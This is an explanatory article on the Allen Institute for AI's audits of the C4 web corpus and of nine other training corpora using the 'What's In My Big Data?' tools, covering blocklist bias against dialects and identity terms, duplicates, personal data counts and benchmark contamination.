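# The Allen Institute for AI's audits of web training data: the C4 documentation and "What's In My Big Data?"

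## How C4 was built and how the two audits were carried out

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has twice examined large collections of text used to train language models. In 2021, its researchers and their partners documented C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google had created to train a model called T5. In 2023, a second team, which included Jesse Dodge and Dirk Groeneveld from the first, built "What's In My Big Data?" (WIMBD), a set of tools for counting and searching in very large text collections, and used it to run sixteen analyses on ten such collections.

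In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model guesses missing or following words in a huge collection of text called the pretraining corpus, and the training program adjusts the model after each guess. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and large corpora contain hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Nobody marks which parts are worth learning. A model trained on little African American English will tend to handle it badly, one trained on text containing a phone number may reproduce the number, and one trained on the questions of a test may score well by recall. Yet developers typically describe how they made a corpus without documenting what it contains, as Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues observe in *What's in My Big Data?* (2023).

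### From Common Crawl to C4

C4 was built from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, which at the time yielded about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, found that most of this text was not prose and that it was full of menus, error messages, gibberish and repeats. They wrote simple rules to clean the April 2019 snapshot.

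Some of the rules applied to individual lines. The team kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. Most menu entries and headings don't end in any of these marks. The team also deleted every line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on.

Other rules removed whole pages. The team dropped any page that had fewer than five sentences or contained "lorem ipsum", a placeholder text used by designers. They also dropped any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in program code and rare in ordinary writing. A single word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", was enough to remove a page, whatever it was about. The team kept only pages that an automatic language detector rated as English with a probability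 of at least 0.99, since most of the tasks they planned for T5 were in English. To remove repeats, they looked for any run of three sentences that occurred more than once in the collection and kept one copy. The result came to about 750 gigabytes.

Raffel and colleagues wrote that they were releasing the dataset through Google's library TensorFlow Datasets. The library mainly provided code, which users had to run to produce the text themselves. Its catalogue lists a download of about 202 kilobytes for English C4 and a finished size of about 807 gigabytes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the first of the two audits, that running the code cost thousands of dollars. They ran it and put the output online for anyone to download. Ai2 therefore states on its *Corpora* page that Google never released C4 and that Dodge's team did. On its page for the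 dataset, Ai2 credits Google with the code and thanks Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, for storing the files.

Dodge and colleagues hosted three versions:

| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| en.noclean | English only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| en.noblocklist | All except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
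| en | All | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

A document here is the text from one web address. The paper's introduction mistakenly refers to 365 million "domains", but its table counts pages, and one domain can hold thousands of pages. The last row is the version meant by "C4" without a suffix.

The second row has about 64% fewer documents and 86% fewer tokens than the first. That drop combines the effects of all the rules except the blocklist and the language test, so it doesn't show what any one of them did. The second and third rows differ only in the blocklist. Ai2 describes en.noblocklist as exactly the same as en, except that the bad-words filter was off. Researchers can therefore read what the blocklist removed by looking at the text that is in en.noblocklist but not in en.

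By subtraction, the blocklist removed roughly 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, or 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. We would expect this difference because a single blocklisted word is enough to remove a page, and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

### The 2021 audit

Good practices for documenting datasets already existed when Dodge and colleagues began, but they were designed for smaller, structured collections made for a particular task. Following them means recording, for instance, who wrote the text, which is often impossible for a scraped web page. Dodge and colleagues proposed that the makers of a web corpus instead document its metadata, the text it includes and the text its filters exclude, and they did so for C4.

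For the metadata, the researchers counted tokens by website and by domain ending, such as .gov or .mil. To estimate when pages were created, they used the Internet Archive's first record of each page in a random sample of one million addresses. The Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses and sometimes first recorded a page months after its creation. To estimate where pages came from, they looked up the country of the hosting server for 175,000 addresses, which may differ from the author's country. The dates and locations are therefore only rough indications.

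The analysis of the included text covered machine-generated writing, test questions from published benchmarks (fixed sets of questions used to score models), and the sentiment of words near the names of ethnic groups. The team searched for exact matches to the test questions, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.

To study the excluded text, they drew 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed, sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters and looked at what each cluster was about. They also compared how often the blocklist removed pages that mentioned particular identities or that a statistical model assigned to particular dialects. This third part of the documentation is the hardest for outsiders to supply, because it requires the corpus as it stood before the filter ran, and the finished file doesn't contain the removed pages.

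The team thought C4 probably contained personal data and copyrighted text, but left measuring them to later work. They opened a public forum for reporting problems and a site where anyone could search for words in C4. They promised to host the search index only until the end of 2021, but Ai2 still had the page online in July 2024.

### Counting with WIMBD

The 2021 paper covered only C4, using methods chosen for that corpus. Elazar and colleagues wanted to compare figures across many corpora, so they wrote general tools and ran them on ten English collections totalling about 35 terabytes.

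| Corpus | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Associated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Imitation of GPT-2's unreleased web data | 7.8 | GPT-2 |
| C4 | Filtered web pages, April 2019 | 154 | T5 |
| mC4-en | English part of the multilingual C4 | 2,703 | umT5 |
| OSCAR | Web pages from Common Crawl | 476 | BLOOM |
| The Pile | 22 selected sources, some repeated on purpose | 286 | GPT-J, Pythia |
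| RedPajama | Reproduction of LLaMA's training data | 1,024 | LLaMA |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 60 | SciBERT |
| peS2o | Cleaned version of S2ORC | 44 | none listed |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 30 | Stable Diffusion |
| The Stack | Program code | 1,526 | StarCoder |

The table includes GPT-2, BLOOM, LLaMA, SciBERT, Stable Diffusion and StarCoder, but their developers did not train them on the exact versions of the corpora that Elazar and colleagues analysed. C4's token count differs slightly from the 156 billion reported in 2021 because the two teams used different software to split text into tokens.

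WIMBD can count and search, and it counts in two ways. Exact counting suits questions with a manageable number of possible answers, such as how many documents come from each website. It uses map-reduce, a standard method for spreading a job over many processors. The program splits the corpus into chunks, each processor counts the documents from each website in its own chunk, and the program adds up the counts. No processor needs to hold the whole corpus in memory, so time is the only limit on the corpus's size.

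That stops working when there are too many possible answers. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and a large corpus contains far too many different 10-grams to keep a separate counter for each. WIMBD instead uses compressed counting, with a table that has a fixed number of slots, each starting at zero. A hash function, which turns any string of text into a number, assigns every n-gram to a slot. Each time the program reads an n-gram, it adds one to that slot, and if the slot's total is high enough, it puts the n-gram on a running list of the most common. The table never stores the n-grams themselves. This saves memory, but it also means the program can't detect a collision, which is when two different n-grams share a slot.

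For example, a tiny corpus might contain three 3-grams, counted in a table with two slots. "Terms of use" occurs 900 times and "purple garden gnome" 3 times, and they share slot 1, which ends at 903. "Of the year" occurs 700 times and has slot 2 to itself. If the last occurrence of "purple garden gnome" brings slot 1 to 880, the program records that phrase with a count of 880. Its list of the two most common 3-grams is then "terms of use" at 903 and "purple garden gnome" at 880. "Of the year" is missing from the list, even though its count of 700 was correct.

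The errors all run in one direction. Write c(x) for the true count of an n-gram x. The final total in its slot is

slot total = c(x) + the sum of c(y) over every other n-gram y in the same slot.

Nothing in the sum is negative, so the count reported for x can be too high but never too low. This is why Elazar and colleagues present their counts of the most common n-grams as upper bounds. A bigger table makes collisions rarer and the bounds tighter. (They describe the counts for the *least* common n-grams as lower bounds, which looks like a mistake, since those come from the same kind of table and collisions inflate them too.)

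WIMBD finds duplicate documents in a similar way. It reduces each document to a short hash and compares the hashes, because holding all of C4's text in memory would take over 800 gigabytes. Two different documents could in principle produce the same hash and be counted as duplicates, so the team repeated the analysis with a different random seed. The counts were the same for all of the more than seven billion hashes. The duplicate figures are therefore exact for practical purposes, unlike the n-gram figures, which are estimates.

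### Searching, and what it cost

The team built its search on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that relies on an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, an inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, so a query does not have to read through the corpus. Users can combine terms with "and" and "or" or search for an exact phrase, but they cannot search for near matches. An exact-phrase search misses a test question with one word changed or a paraphrase of a news story, which limits all of WIMBD's findings about test questions in training data.

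The C4 index covers all three hosted versions, according to Rust Digger's copy of the project's documentation, *How to use Elastic Search*. WIMBD's description of its search package lists the index at 1.07 billion documents, close to the size of the uncleaned version. A search that isn't restricted to the "en" subset will therefore also return pages that the filters removed.

Elazar and colleagues timed their analyses of C4 on one rented machine with 224 processors (CPUs), at $9.46 an hour. The analyses took just under 47 hours in total and cost about $443. Finding duplicates took less than nine minutes, and finding personal data took 25. Finding the most common 10-grams took almost nine hours, and measuring the sentiment of sentences with demographic terms took almost twelve. These totals include a check for only one of the 82 benchmarks that the team examined, a 500-question reasoning test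 called COPA. They also leave out hosting the Elasticsearch index, which takes days to build for a large corpus and which the team calls costly to keep running. The $443 is still well below the thousands of dollars it took to generate C4.

Others have since worked on the search problem. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) also uses Elasticsearch and reports a top indexing speed of around 10,000 documents a second on fast storage. At that rate, an index the size of WIMBD's for C4 would take about 30 hours to build. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) finds similar phrases as well as exact matches in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, but its index for 6.7 terabytes of text takes up 21.6 terabytes of disk space, including the raw text.

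It is unclear whether Ai2 still maintains WIMBD in late 2026. The code is available, but the latest release of the command-line program was still version 0.3.0 in June 2026. The project's website, with Ai2's *About WIMBD* page, was online in April 2025, but its status since then is uncertain. The status of the search indexes, which require an access key from Ai2, is also uncertain. Anyone with a large enough machine can still run the counting tools on their own corpus. The C4 files seem more likely to stay available. Ai2 still offered them on Hugging Face in May 2026, and in August Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage there, to nearly two petabytes.

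## The blocklist, and text by and about minority groups

The list of banned words that Google's engineers used to clean C4 came from Shutterstock, a stock image company that wanted to keep certain words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's engineers describe their test on the page that accompanies the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012): "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the answer subjective and expect it to vary between cultures. The list covers 28 languages, including Klingon, and the company invites the public to add to it. Dodge and colleagues give the same origin, citing a 2021 WIRED article by Tom Simonite.

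The blocklist includes the word "sex". Leaving that word out of an image search's suggestions does little harm, but deleting every web page that contains it also removes pages on sex education and sex discrimination. Google's team built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex", and T5 processes the word as "s" followed by "ex".

### What the list removed

Most of what the blocklist removed was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted their sample of removed pages into 50 clusters, and only 16, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. Not all of the remaining 69% was harmless, since some clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster is only a rough guide to any single page in it.

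The team next asked whether the list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned particular groups. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white", and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a term t, the standard formula is

PMI(t, removed) = log [ P(t and removed) / (P(t) × P(removed)) ] = log [ P(removed given t) / P(removed) ].

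Here P(t) is the share of all pages that mention the term, and P(removed) is the share of all pages that the list removed, about 8%. A PMI of zero means the list removed about 8% of the pages that mention the term. If it removed 16% of them, the PMI would be log 2.

Terms for sexual orientations ("lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest scores, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. Part of that gap may come from the patterns. "Black" and "white" also match pages about shoes or paint, which pulls their scores towards the average, whereas "lesbian" has hardly any other meaning.

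A high score doesn't show that the removals were mistaken, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 pages. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the pages were what the filter was meant to catch. If the team read 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest, the margins of error run from roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Several of the wrongly removed pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage, and the "sex" in "same-sex" may have been enough to remove them.

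The third test concerned the language of the pages. Dodge and colleagues labelled each page with the most probable of four varieties of English, as estimated by a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. They didn't try to guess who had written each page, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. The labels played no part in the blocklist's removal of pages.

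The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English and 7.2% of those labelled "other". In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages had the White-aligned label, 0.07% the African American label and 0.09% the Hispanic-aligned label.

### Page length and scarcity

Two rough calculations, neither of them in the 2021 paper, help to interpret these figures. One concerns page length. Because the list hit long pages harder, a group whose pages happened to be long would lose more of them whatever they were about. Suppose that every token has the same small chance of being a banned word, and that the list removes 8% of pages with 430 tokens, the average length of the pages that survived. Then, for pages with n tokens,

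share removed = 1 − 0.92^(n/430).

The share is 24% at 1,400 tokens, the average length of the removed pages, so length alone can triple the rate of removal. Pages in African American English would have to be about 2,800 tokens long to reach 42%, but some evidence suggests that they are comparatively short. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) re-examined C4 and eleven other corpora for African American English, which it calls African American Language. In its sample from one of these, RedPajama-v2, texts with that label had an average length of 510, against 785 for texts with the White-aligned label. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the dialect result. It may have raised the PMI scores, because a long page is more likely both to mention an identity and to contain a banned word. But that would apply to all 22 patterns and wouldn't easily explain why sexual orientations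 had the highest scores.

The other calculation estimates how much African American English C4 would contain without the blocklist. It makes up 0.07% of C4's 365 million pages, or about 256,000 pages. If these are the 58% that survived, there were about 441,000 before, or 0.11% of the 395 million pages in the version without the blocklist. Deas and colleagues later counted them directly and found 447,032 pages, also 0.11%.

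The blocklist therefore removed a large part of the African American English, but there was very little to begin with, so the list explains little of the scarcity. C4's other filters may have removed some too, since they were also applied to the version without the blocklist. For example, C4 kept only lines that ended in punctuation, which informal writing often lacks. But the shares are also tiny in corpora made with other filters. Deas and colleagues found 0.12% in RefinedWeb, 0.03% in OpenWebText and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which had the least filtering and the highest share. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because natural conversation in African American English is rarely available as text online.

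### Can the dialect labels be trusted?

All these shares depend on a model trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. Deas and colleagues used the same model to find web pages in African American English, then asked three self-described native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics to check 1,054 of them. Most of the labels were wrong, especially at high probabilities. The judges saw features of African American English in 45% of the pages the model had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

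The judges checked only pages with a probability of 50% or more. About 60,000 of the 280,604 pages with the label in C4 met that threshold.

The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that the model labels African American English, many of which contain none. Pages full of rap titles are likely to include swear words, which may have raised the rate. The true rate could also be higher, if the mislabelled pages had fewer blocked words than the genuine ones. Deas and colleagues also used a different program, which detects 17 grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Among the labelled pages, all 17 were less common after the blocklist than before it. This supports the direction of the result, and is better evidence than the labels alone that the blocklist affected the dialect itself.

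The judges also thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw features of the dialect. Most of these doubtful texts didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the labelled pages in C4 shared at least one run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The judges considered 28.9% of the surviving texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyped, but their agreement on both labels was close to chance, so these two figures deserve little weight. Both proportions were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the filter did remove some of the text it was meant to remove. Switching it off would bring back more text in the dialect, along with more lyrics and caricature.

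### Why Google's team used it

Will Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023) gives the creators' side, based on a July 2022 interview with an unnamed creator of C4. Google's lawyers had final say over the dataset. They let the team use only public sources, which ruled out Google's own, better-controlled web crawl, and they allowed it to release the code but not the data. Google also would not have let the engineers publish their own list of banned words.

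None of the nine engineers working on T5 was "the dataset person". They had little time for curation and were reluctant to decide for everyone else what counted as good web content, so they used an existing public list of over 400 words. The creator called it "the best bad option" and described the loss of text about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended".

From this Orr argues that auditing a dataset's contents can reveal harm but can't show why its makers chose as they did, or how to improve the way people make datasets. This is a good point, and it affects what advice is useful. Someone who had seen only the files might have told Google to write a better list, which its lawyers would have blocked. Dodge and colleagues instead advised against blocklists altogether, which the team could have followed without publishing any list. But the interview is one person's account,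 given three years after the event, and the interviewee doesn't dispute any of the measurements. Borrowing a list also still brought personal judgement into C4, because Shutterstock's engineers had made the list with image searches in mind.

### What the list missed

Elazar and colleagues used two methods to measure the toxic language left in C4 after the blocklist filter. They searched for terms from a published lexicon, and they ran a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. The classifier judged each sentence separately, and the team counted a page as toxic if it contained even one toxic sentence.

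The lexicon flagged 0.01% of C4's pages as toxic, the lowest share in any of the ten corpora, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. The two figures were much closer for OSCAR, another corpus from Common Crawl, at 8.97% and 9.58%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier detected subtler language that a list of words can't catch. This is plausible, since people can be hateful without using any banned word. But some of the 5.75% may also be false alarms, because a page counted as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence, which gave it many chances to make a mistake.

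The lexicon separates possibly offensive terms for minorities from other offensive words. In C4 the team found about 158,000 uses of the minority terms and 47 of the other words. It attributes the second figure to differences between its lexicon and the Shutterstock list used to filter C4. Relative to the size of each corpus, the minority terms are about 18 times rarer in C4 than in OSCAR, while the other offensive words are more than a million times rarer. The comparison is loose because OSCAR comes from different crawls, but it suggests that the Shutterstock list covers general swearing almost completely and insults to minorities much less well. The list let some abuse of minorities through, even though it removed many harmless pages about gay people.

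Words on the blocklist can still appear in C4. Orr mentions the Washington Post's count of more than 72,000 uses of "swastika", which is on the list. The list accepts contributions, so someone may have added the word after Google used the list.

### Sentiment around ethnic groups

Text that passes every filter can still describe some groups less favourably than others. Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between such text and the behaviour of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model made by training T5 further. They gave it 294,000 questions that each compared two of 15 ethnicities without giving any basis for an answer. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the model is asked which of them was a bad driver. A matching question is about something good. The model favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time, the highest rate for any group, and "Arab" 37.0% of the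 time, almost the lowest.

The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that contained "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive in the paragraphs with "Jewish" and 65.7% in those with "Arab". The gap in the model is in the same direction, but the researchers say they have not shown that one gap caused the other.

The 7.5-point gap also depends on the word list used to measure sentiment. It comes from the list the researchers trusted most, and shrinks to 2.0 and 1.4 points with two others. The researchers compared only two of the 15 groups and chose them partly because the model's results for them differed so much, so the data can't show whether sentiment in C4 tracks the model's preferences in general. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering data, which could have added bias. A stronger test would be to train the same model on versions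 of C4 with different sentiment and compare the results.

The gap also varied by source. It was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and practically zero in Al Jazeera articles, although these counts are based on only a few thousand words per group. Elazar and colleagues later measured sentiment around terms for gender, religion and race in nine corpora. Sentiment was neutral or slightly positive for most terms, but sentences with racial terms containing "black" were more negative in every corpus. An earlier analysis in the Pile's paper found slightly negative sentiment for most terms, probably because it calculated sentiment differently.

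### What newer corpora use instead

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers keep harmful text out of training data. Some developers still used word lists or similar rules. Others trained toxicity classifiers, blocked whole websites or kept only pages that resembled a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no method.

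The two researchers also ran seven filters on English pages from the August 2024 Common Crawl. They looked at sentences that named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of sentences that five of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
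|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to WebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Shutterstock's list removed sentences naming women almost twice as often as those naming men. The FastText classifier removed far less text but had a larger relative gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but the two similarity filters, which removed by far the most text, removed more sentences about men. The test also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

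Switching to classifiers doesn't remove the dialect problem either. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than White-aligned English. However, they selected the texts with the same tweet-trained model and used only those it scored at 80% or higher. In that range, the judges had confirmed fewer than a third of the model's labels in C4.

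Many builders now look for banned words in a page's web address rather than in its text. This should spare a news report on same-sex marriage while still removing most pornographic sites. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses this method, which removes about 1% of the pages. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model, calls lists of blocked addresses common practice and cites the 2021 audit in support. The citation is odd because the audit examined a list of words in the text and advised against filtering that way.

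*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes another approach, used for a Portuguese corpus. The developers scored every page for toxicity and moved the most toxic pages into a separate subset, which they published alongside the main one. The removed text is roughly 2 billion tokens out of 320 billion. Anyone can inspect it directly, whereas Dodge's team had to rebuild C4 to see what its filters had removed.

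Some evidence also favors filtering much less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers) did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for long enough. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might start to give better results at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They judged the models mainly by how well they predicted text from three cleaned collections, including C4. They did not measure toxicity, the concern behind the blocklist, or how well the models handled different dialects, a concern of the blocklist's critics.

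## Duplicates, personal data and test questions in the corpora

Google's team also tried to keep repeated text out of C4. Elazar and colleagues compared document hashes and found no identical documents in C4 or OpenWebText and very few in mC4-en, peS2o and The Stack. In the other five corpora, between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one exact copy in the same corpus.

| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Documents surplus to one copy each | Most repeated text | Copies |
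|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 66% | 35% | A short settings file for Apple's Xcode | 3,775 |
| LAION-2B-en | 54% | 39% | "Front Cover" | 1,003,863 |
| RedPajama | 49% | 26% | A blank record for a plant name | 213,922 |
| OSCAR | 38% | 34% | A forum's notice about logging in | 1,790,064 |
| S2ORC | 33% | 17% | A notice that an abstract is missing | 35 |

The 49% for RedPajama counts every document that has a duplicate, including the one in each group that a cleaning program would keep. The corpus has 459.5 million such documents in 218.9 million groups, so keeping one from each group would remove 240.7 million documents, or 26% of the corpus. The other surplus figures were calculated with the same subtraction, which isn't in the paper.

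The duplicates have different causes. The Pile's creators deliberately included some sources more than once, and its groups of duplicates contain only about two documents on average. OSCAR's groups average eight documents, and the largest consist of standard website notices. A warning that JavaScript is disabled occurs 990,000 times. C4's rule against lines containing "Javascript" was meant to remove such warnings.

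It is less clear how much duplicates harm a model. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked duplicates to less efficient training and to models memorising text, but they also cite a later study that found contradictory evidence using a corpus with less scraped web text.

### What a hash misses

Changing a single comma gives a document a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies. Ai2 made peS2o by cleaning S2ORC, yet the method finds no documents in common between the two because the papers are formatted differently in each.

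Elazar and colleagues looked for near-copies by plotting the number of documents of each length. They expected a smooth curve, so a spike at one exact length suggested that a program had produced many pages from one template. C4 had several spikes. Some came from a reverse phone lookup site, where each page had the same text around a different phone number. Others came from snippets of JavaScript, or from pages that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

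C4's filter removes repeated runs of three sentences, but it can miss pages built from the same template if each has a different phone number that appears often enough to make every run unique. It also doesn't remove single repeated sentences. At least four of the ten most common 10-grams in C4 are overlapping pieces of one sentence from blogs, which begins "You can follow any responses to this entry". Each piece occurs about 750,000 times.

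The most common 10-gram in C4 is a row of ten question marks, which occurs 9 million times. That total includes overlaps, so a single row of twenty question marks adds eleven to the count. The team read 100 documents with such rows and attributed 68% to the author's style, 18% to noise and 14% to formatting. A filter that treated every row of question marks as junk would therefore mostly remove text whose authors used them for emphasis.

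While Ai2's researchers were building their own corpus, Dolma, WIMBD's counts exposed bugs in their first program for removing duplicates.

### Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses

Elazar and colleagues searched all ten corpora for personal data, which the 2021 audit had left to later work. They looked for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) because each has a fairly regular format that a program can find with a pattern called a regular expression. The phone pattern matches three digits, three more, then four, with optional brackets, spaces, dots or hyphens. The program then discarded phone and IP matches that had "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" within 50 characters, since these were probably book numbers or references.

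Some of the remaining matches were still wrong. In C4, the phone pattern matched part of a property listing's reference number, and the IP pattern matched the version number of a piece of software. To correct for this, the team checked 100 matches of each type in each corpus by hand, where its sample had that many. It then multiplied the total number of matches by the precision, the share that were correct. For phone numbers in C4, the calculation was

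21,415,433 matches × 0.92 = about 19.7 million phone numbers.

The same method gave 7.6 million email addresses in C4, at 99% precision, and 0.8 million IP addresses, at 56%. For mC4-en it gave about 4 billion phone numbers, at 66%. Because only 100 matches were checked, the true number of phone numbers among the mC4-en matches could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6 billion, even if the sample was random.

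The estimates for academic papers are much weaker. The team's sample of S2ORC contained one phone match, which was correct, so the paper reports 100% precision and 1.5 million phone numbers. The sample contained no IP matches, so the paper reports zero precision and no IP addresses, although the full search had found 373,095 possible ones.

Elazar and colleagues did not estimate recall, the share of all the personal data that the search found, and recall can be low even when precision is good. They warn that their three types are only a small part of the personal information in the corpora. The patterns can't find names, home addresses or medical details. The phone pattern fits North American numbers and misses many from elsewhere, such as a London number written as 020 followed by two groups of four digits. Some of the correct matches, however, belong to companies or government offices rather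 than private individuals. The counts are best read as estimates of how many strings of three particular kinds a corpus contains, and the team didn't claim to measure how sensitive those strings were.

### An error in the rates per token

Larger corpora tend to contain more phone numbers, so Elazar and colleagues also divided each count by the number of tokens in the corpus. Three rows of the resulting table appear to be wrong. In each, the printed rate matches the corpus's count divided by a different corpus's token total: mC4-en's total for C4, OSCAR's for mC4-en, and C4's for OSCAR. The table below compares the printed rates, converted to matches per million tokens, with rates recalculated from the paper's counts and token totals.

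| Corpus | Emails, printed | Emails, recalculated | Phones, printed | Phones, recalculated | IPs, printed | IPs, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3 | 50 | 7 | 128 | 0 | 5 |
| OSCAR | 409 | 132 | 698 | 225 | 21 | 7 |
| mC4-en | 423 | 74 | 8,546 | 1,505 | 206 | 36 |

The printed rates make C4 look almost free of personal data, with as few email addresses per token as the program code in The Stack. C4's actual rate is close to OpenWebText's 47 per million tokens. "What's In My Big Data?" also states that mC4-en has the most personal data even after allowing for its size. With the correct rates, this is true for phone numbers and IP addresses, but OSCAR has the highest rate for email addresses. Elazar and colleagues printed the same table in the version they published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The mistake in the rates doesn't affect the total counts.

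### Two definitions of contamination

The two audits seem to disagree most about test questions. Dodge and colleagues describe two ways a benchmark can get into a web corpus. Its makers may have built it from web pages, or someone may have put the finished test online, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Many benchmark items have two parts. Each QNLI item, for example, has a question and a sentence from Wikipedia, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for each part separately. Elazar and colleagues counted an item only if a single document contained all its parts, because one part alone can easily occur online for unrelated reasons. The two searches produced very different results for the same benchmarks in C4.

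| Benchmark | First part found (2021) | Second part found (2021) | Both in one document (WIMBD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (sentence, question) | 53.6% | 1.8% | 0.13% |
| STS-B (two sentences) | 18.3% | 18.6% | 3.48% |
| MNLI (premise, hypothesis) | 15.2% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| RTE (two passages) | 6.0% | 10.8% | 0.20% |
| MRPC (two sentences) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.06% |

These figures are compatible. C4 contains over half of the QNLI sentences because it includes a lot of Wikipedia, but it has very few of the questions and hardly ever has a question together with its sentence. Training on C4 therefore exposes a model to much of QNLI's source material but almost none of the test. WIMBD's definition is the better guide to whether a corpus contains the test itself.

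Searching for a single part is still useful when that part is the answer. In XSum, for instance, a model has to summarise a news article in one sentence, and 15.5% of the reference summaries appeared word for word in C4. For a similar test based on short Reddit summaries, the figure was 24.9%. A model could repeat such a summary from memory. WIMBD didn't look for answers, because the same answer can take different forms, such as "entailment" in one copy of a test and "0" in another.

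### Which tests turned up

Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora, C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama, for 82 datasets. They took these from PromptSource, a collection of 279 datasets, and left out any with only one input, such as most sentiment tests. For 67 of the 82, each corpus contained less than 5% of the dataset. The paper describes these 67 as absent, but "largely absent" would be more accurate, since RedPajama, for example, contained 4.3% of XSum.

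Some of the 15 others are repeats. RTE, STS-B and a diagnostic test each appear twice under different names, with identical results. SICK appears both under its own name and as the 2014 competition that used it. That leaves about 11 distinct tests, of which five exceeded 5% in C4. "What's In My Big Data?" says in its summary that GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular sets of language tests, are unusable for fair evaluation because the corpora contain items from them. This is too sweeping for C4, where no GLUE test was above 3.5%.

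COPA had the highest rate. RedPajama contained all 500 of its questions, while C4 contained 0.6% of them. A single file containing the whole test can produce a rate of 100%. RedPajama includes code from GitHub, where Dodge and colleagues had already found a copy of the COPA test, so a copied file is a likely explanation, although the rate alone can't confirm it.

The highest rate in C4 was 64%, for WiC. Each WiC item gives two sentences that contain the same word, and the model decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. The matches may come from online dictionaries. WiC's makers probably took its sentences from dictionary entries, and if so, a page about one word could easily contain both sentences of an item without any connection to the test. WIMBD's requirement that both parts appear together would not exclude these matches.

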